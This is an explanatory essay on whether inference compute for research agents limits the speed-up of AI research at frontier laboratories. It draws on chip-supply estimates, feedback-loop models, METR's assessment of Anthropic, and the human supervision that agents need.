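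The total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If research agents kept a constant share of the chips, their inference compute would grow at the same rate. Judging by price data, inference efficiency also improves roughly threefold a year, so their effective inference compute would grow about tenfold. If the chip supply stopped growing, effective inference compute would still grow about threefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, growth in the chip supply would therefore account for about half of the growth in AI research labour, or nearly two thirds if efficiency only doubled each year.

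Inference compute for research can temporarily grow much faster than a company's total stock of chips, because the company can move chips from other uses. Suppose a company has 3.3 times as many chips as a year ago and has raised the share used by research agents from 2% to 20%. Its agents now have 33 times as much inference compute. The company can't raise the share tenfold again, because that would take twice as many chips as it owns. A shift like this may have happened since coding agents became common in 2025. If so, growth in inference compute for research will slow as the agents' share levels off, even if chip production doesn't slow.

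### How laboratories divide their compute

Cunningham and colleagues cite another Epoch AI estimate, that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. They class the other 90% as experimental compute, meaning training that did not directly affect the weights of a public product. Denain and Wu later found similar ratios for Chinese companies, as did Morrison and colleagues (2026) for OLMo 3, a family of open models. The ratio depends heavily on what counts as an experiment. Whitfill and Wu assumed that experiments used only a third as much compute as training.

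These estimates do not separate out research agents, which did little of the work in 2024. No laboratory publishes the share of its R&D spending that goes to inference. In their table of existing evidence, Cunningham and colleagues list "No data available" for both this share and its growth rate.

Researchers' salaries give a rough idea of how large inference's share of R&D spending could be. A 2024 estimate in the same table puts them at around a third of the cost of training models. If that also held for R&D as a whole, compute of all kinds would make up the other two thirds. Agents would then have to use three quarters of all R&D compute for inference to reach 50% of R&D spending, the share that the threshold calculation requires at γ = 0.3. That would be a large change from 2024, when experiments and training used nearly all R&D compute.

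The available figures on scale are counts of agents. Anthropic reported running roughly 30,000 at once in September 2026, and OpenAI used about 10,000 on the Navier–Stokes problem. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips used to train a frontier model of early 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, far more than either count. Research agents might therefore use a small part of the available chips, but an agent can use far more compute than a single copy in that estimate, especially if it reasons at length or starts other agents. Running 30,000 agents around the clock would cost about $260 million a year at $1 an hour per agent, or $2.6 billion at $10. Because the compute per agent is unknown, the agents' share of the budget is uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

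### Customers, memory and power

Paying customers compete with research agents for chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. The supply of chips grew more slowly than revenue in the last two of these periods. Customers must therefore be taking a growing share of chips, unless each chip that serves them earns more than before. Better inference efficiency can raise earnings per chip, so fast revenue growth does not prove that research's share is shrinking.

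A company also has to decide what a chip is worth in each use. Serving customers brings in money now, while running research agents might produce a better model in six months. When chips are scarce, a company that needs cash or fears losing customers may give the agents less compute, even if the research would have been more valuable in the end.

Memory limits how many agents a set of chips can run at once. A server has to hold the model's weights, which all its agents share, and a record of the text each agent is working on. Suppose a server has 1,000 gigabytes of memory and the weights take up 600. If each agent's record takes 4 gigabytes, the server can hold 100 agents. If longer tasks double each record to 8 gigabytes, it can hold only 50, however fast its processors are. Research agents often work on long tasks, so this limit affects them more than a chatbot that answers short questions.

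Electricity can also limit research compute. When a data centre is already using all the power it can get, its owner can run more research agents only by stopping something else or by replacing old chips with ones that do more work per watt. Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on future compute. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that faster research will put more pressure on power and computer time, because a team that writes code in hours instead of days still has to test it. He gives no data on how tight either limit is.

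### Revenue that pays for more inference

A better model can also relieve a shortage of chips, because it brings in revenue that pays for more of them. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a loop through output, Y, which can stand for either the whole economy or the revenue of one AI company. Capability raises output, and the company invests the extra money in compute and data. With D for data, progress sustains an acceleration when

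ε(Ȧ,C)·ε(C,A) / [1−ε(Ȧ,A)] + ε(Y,C)·[ε(C,T)+ε(C,D)] + ε(C,A)·ε(Y,C)·[ε(Ȧ,E)+ε(Ȧ,K)] / [1−ε(Ȧ,A)] > 1.

The first term is the core feedback loop. The second covers training compute and data, which raise capability directly. The third covers the compute that a company buys for experiments and research agents. Inference compute contributes this part of it:

ε(C,A)·ε(Y,C)·ε(Ȧ,K) / [1−ε(Ȧ,A)].

If capability has no effect on revenue, ε(Y,C) is zero and only the core loop remains.

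This example reuses the invented values from the earlier example on inference efficiency: 0.3 for past discoveries, 0.8 for the response to capability and 0.5 for ε(C,A), which give a core loop of 0.57. The additional assumptions are that ε(C,T) is 0.5, that 1% more capability raises revenue by 0.5%, that discovery has an elasticity of 0.3 to experimental compute and 0.4 to inference compute, and that extra data add nothing.

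| Loop | Strength |
|---|---|
| Core loop | 0.57 |
| Revenue that buys training compute | 0.25 |
| Revenue that buys experimental compute | 0.11 |
| Revenue that buys inference compute | 0.14 |
| Total | 1.07 |

In this example, progress accelerates only because the company spends some of its revenue on inference for research. Without that spending, the total would be 0.93.

The condition assumes that 1% more revenue leads to 1% more investment in every kind of compute, with chip prices unchanged. That is reasonable for a small company but doubtful for the largest AI companies. If higher prices meant that 1% more revenue bought only 0.5% more compute, the three revenue loops would be half as strong and the total would fall to 0.82.

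Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If a company started with 5% of the world's chips and increased its chips tenfold a year while the world total grew 3.3-fold a year, it would need 15% of the total after one year, 46% after two and more than the entire supply after three. A company with fast-growing revenue can therefore increase its share of the chips quickly, but the total can't grow faster until manufacturers expand.

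A company can run a better algorithm on its existing chips within weeks, whereas new factories and data centres take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues leave the larger economic loops out of their calibration partly because they expect them to be slower.

### METR's access to Anthropic

The closest outside look at a laboratory's research so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic. Infobae reports that METR worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether capabilities were improving faster and how much of any acceleration came from AI. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data Anthropic shared, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, code output, staff surveys and past gains in training efficiency. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

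METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is a 1.9-fold acceleration (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Infobae reports two reasons from the assessment why the estimate could be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI systems may be improving faster on these than on other work. Progress may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

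Anthropic's redactions to the report, which was originally about 100 pages long, prevent readers from checking most of METR's reasoning. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full report would probably not have settled the matter either. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details about what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

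An outside assessment is still more useful than Anthropic's own account, which METR has twice found inadequate. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI could do all the work. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of an August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

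### What the assessment found about compute

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Compute may still have played a part, because Anthropic could have greatly increased the compute for experiments and agents while training compute kept growing at its earlier rate.

To support his objection to METR's figure of 80% for AI's share of the acceleration, Tadepalli uses an equation from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

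(labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles its R&D compute to match, progress is twice as fast. Without the extra compute, it would be only 1.46 times as fast. Labour therefore accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with his conclusion that AI's share is below half.

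AI labour can grow through better models or more inference compute, and the labour term does not separate the two. Under the working formula N = K · C^γ, the 16-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8 had the same effect as multiplying inference compute by 11 at γ = 0.15, or by about 120 at γ = 0.3. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much inference compute it gave its agents over that period. If the amount grew 30-fold, better models would have contributed less than the extra compute at γ = 0.15 and more at γ = 0.3.

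METR probably knows more, because the data it saw included Anthropic's spending on inference for AI agents over time and improvements in inference efficiency. But its published conclusion about bottlenecks does not mention inference compute. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experimental compute or data would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted METR's discussion of individual bottlenecks. METR may have left out inference compute because it saw no problem there, because it treated agents as part of another category, or because it could not publish what it found.

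### Twofold progress and a weak loop

In September, before METR finished its work, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration. The Claude Opus 5.5 system card, published that month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi. The Haiku 5.5 system card estimated 1.7. METR estimated 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that three of those models finished training between July and October.

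These findings are compatible, because METR's confidence interval includes both 1.5 and 2, and a few months of results from new models cannot show that a twofold pace is sustained. The difference still matters in practice. Ajeya Cotra of METR reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

Naam's claim that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself is harder to reconcile with METR's estimate. A loop can speed up progress a great deal without sustaining an acceleration. Suppose each 1% gain in capability leads to a further gain of 0.5%, which leads to another of 0.25%, and so on. The gains add up to 2%, so the loop doubles the effect of everything that improves models from outside it, including new chips and human work. In general, if the core loop has strength L in the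 condition of Cunningham and colleagues, below the threshold of 1, steady progress with the loop is

1 / (1 − L)

times as fast as without it.

The table applies this formula to the 1.9-fold pace. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.72. For comparison, the last two rows start from Naam's claim and assume he measures the loop on the same scale. The calculation is a rough illustration and comes from neither METR nor Naam.

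| Share of the acceleration due to AI | Pace with AI's contribution alone | Strength of the loop (L) | How much stronger it must be to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.72 | 0.42 | 2.4 times |
| 50% | 1.45 | 0.31 | 3.2 times |
| 28% | 1.25 | 0.20 | 5 times |
| 12% | 1.11 | 0.10 | 10 times |

METR's result would therefore put the loop well below the threshold even if AI caused most of the acceleration. Naam's range would fit if AI caused about an eighth to a quarter of it, less than either METR or Tadepalli's upper limit suggests.

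The formula applies to progress at a steady rate, which Anthropic may not have reached. A company that has just started using agents on a large scale gets a one-off boost, which would make the loop look stronger than it is. But if models have recently become much more useful to researchers, much of the effect has yet to show up in finished models, and the loop may already be stronger than the table implies. METR's estimate therefore counts against Naam's case that the loop is very weak, but does not refute it.

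### People may be the tighter limit for now

Laboratories' own measurements suggest that a shortage of human attention limits research more than a shortage of inference compute does. If inference compute were the limit, laboratories would probably have more useful work for agents than they have chips to run them.

Naam describes data from OpenAI's report on research acceleration, in which the company's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks on which they succeeded 80% of the time would take a person about 15 minutes, and that length did not increase much over the first seven months of 2026. Converting GPT-5.6 Sol's benchmark scores into a task length would give about four hours, 16 times as long. Naam acknowledges that OpenAI's tasks differ from those in METR's tests, but he thinks the gap is too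 large for that to explain. He also describes a chart from Anthropic in which models collaborate on or lead more than 90% of research and development tasks but complete none autonomously.

The need for human help can limit the number of agents a laboratory can use. For a rough estimate, suppose each task takes an agent ten minutes, 14% of tasks need human help, and each intervention takes five minutes. An agent then needs help about once every 76 minutes, so one person can keep about 15 agents busy. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers could use about 15,000 agents, or fewer if people also had to check the successful work. More chips would not help the laboratory much. Cunningham and colleagues argue more generally that if inference compute grows much faster than human labour, additional compute becomes less valuable.

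By the same calculation, inference compute could quickly become scarce. If a better model needed help on only 2% of tasks, one person could keep about 100 agents busy, and the laboratory would want nearly seven times as many agents as before. It could not expand its stock of chips that much within a few months. A laboratory may therefore have enough inference compute for models that mainly assist people but too little for a successor that can work alone.

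METR's findings suggest that this change has not happened yet but may be near. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

### Why fast growth in chips hides the bottleneck

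METR's evidence comes from a period when the supply of chips was growing rapidly, so it cannot show how much model improvements would have contributed if inference compute had grown slowly.

The two formulas from the earlier example show why if we compare two cases. One formula treats the inputs as strong complements (σ = 0.5), and the other is the square root of C × K (σ = 1). In the first case, both inputs start at 1 and grow 3.3-fold a year on the example's scales. In the second, the chip input stops growing after the first year while capability keeps improving.

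| Situation | AI labour if σ = 0.5 | AI labour if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| After one year, both inputs growing | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| After three years, both still growing | 35.9 | 35.9 |
| After two years, chips fixed since the first | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| After three years, chips fixed since the first | 6.0 | 10.9 |

The formulas give identical results as long as both inputs grow together, so no one could tell from the first two rows alone which is correct, however accurate the data. The results differ once the number of chips stops growing, but the difference is still modest a year later. By the third year, a further 1% gain in capability adds 0.5% to AI labour if σ is 1, but only 0.08% if σ is 0.5.

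A slowdown in AI progress would not prove a bottleneck either. Even with σ at 1, fixing the number of chips reduces AI labour in the third year from 35.9 to 10.9, because inference compute also contributes to AI labour. To detect the bottleneck, researchers would have to show that capability gains had become less useful.

The most informative periods are therefore those in which one input changes without the other. A laboratory might release a better model internally while keeping its agents' allowance of chips the same, or double the allowance months after the last new model. Comparing research output before and after several such changes would help estimate σ more than another year of data in which all the inputs grew together. The laboratory would have to account for changes in experimental compute, which it might reallocate at the same time.

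### Records that would reveal a shortage

Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish several of the missing numbers:

- spending on inference for research and on experiments, by research area and over time;
- the size of the research staff, divided by seniority and into researchers and engineers;
- total R&D spending each year, with an index of how the prices of its inputs changed;
- the growth of training efficiency inside the company, along with the training compute used for recent models;
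- the share of technical advances that AI produced.

The price index is necessary because compute prices fall quickly while wages do not. If a laboratory's R&D spending triples and its inputs become 20% cheaper on average, its research effort grows 3.75-fold. Counting only dollars would underestimate this growth and so overestimate the return to research. No standard price index fits AI research, so each laboratory would have to build its own.

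These data would show how much inference compute research receives, but a large share of spending would not prove a shortage. To help identify one, a laboratory could also report how long agents and experiments wait for chips. Long queues for agents while the machines for experiments sat idle would suggest too little inference compute. If experiments were backlogged instead, the shortage would more likely be in compute for running them. The number of agents would be more useful alongside the average compute per agent and the hours people spent supervising them.

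Anthropic evidently keeps at least some of these records, since METR saw its spending on agents over time. It could protect its secrets by publishing shares or growth rates instead of absolute amounts, as it already does with the share of research that Claude leads. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic planned to release, within weeks, its own analysis of how fast it is progressing. Publishing just the agents' share of R&D compute each quarter would fill the blank in Cunningham and colleagues' table and reveal little about how Anthropic trains its models.
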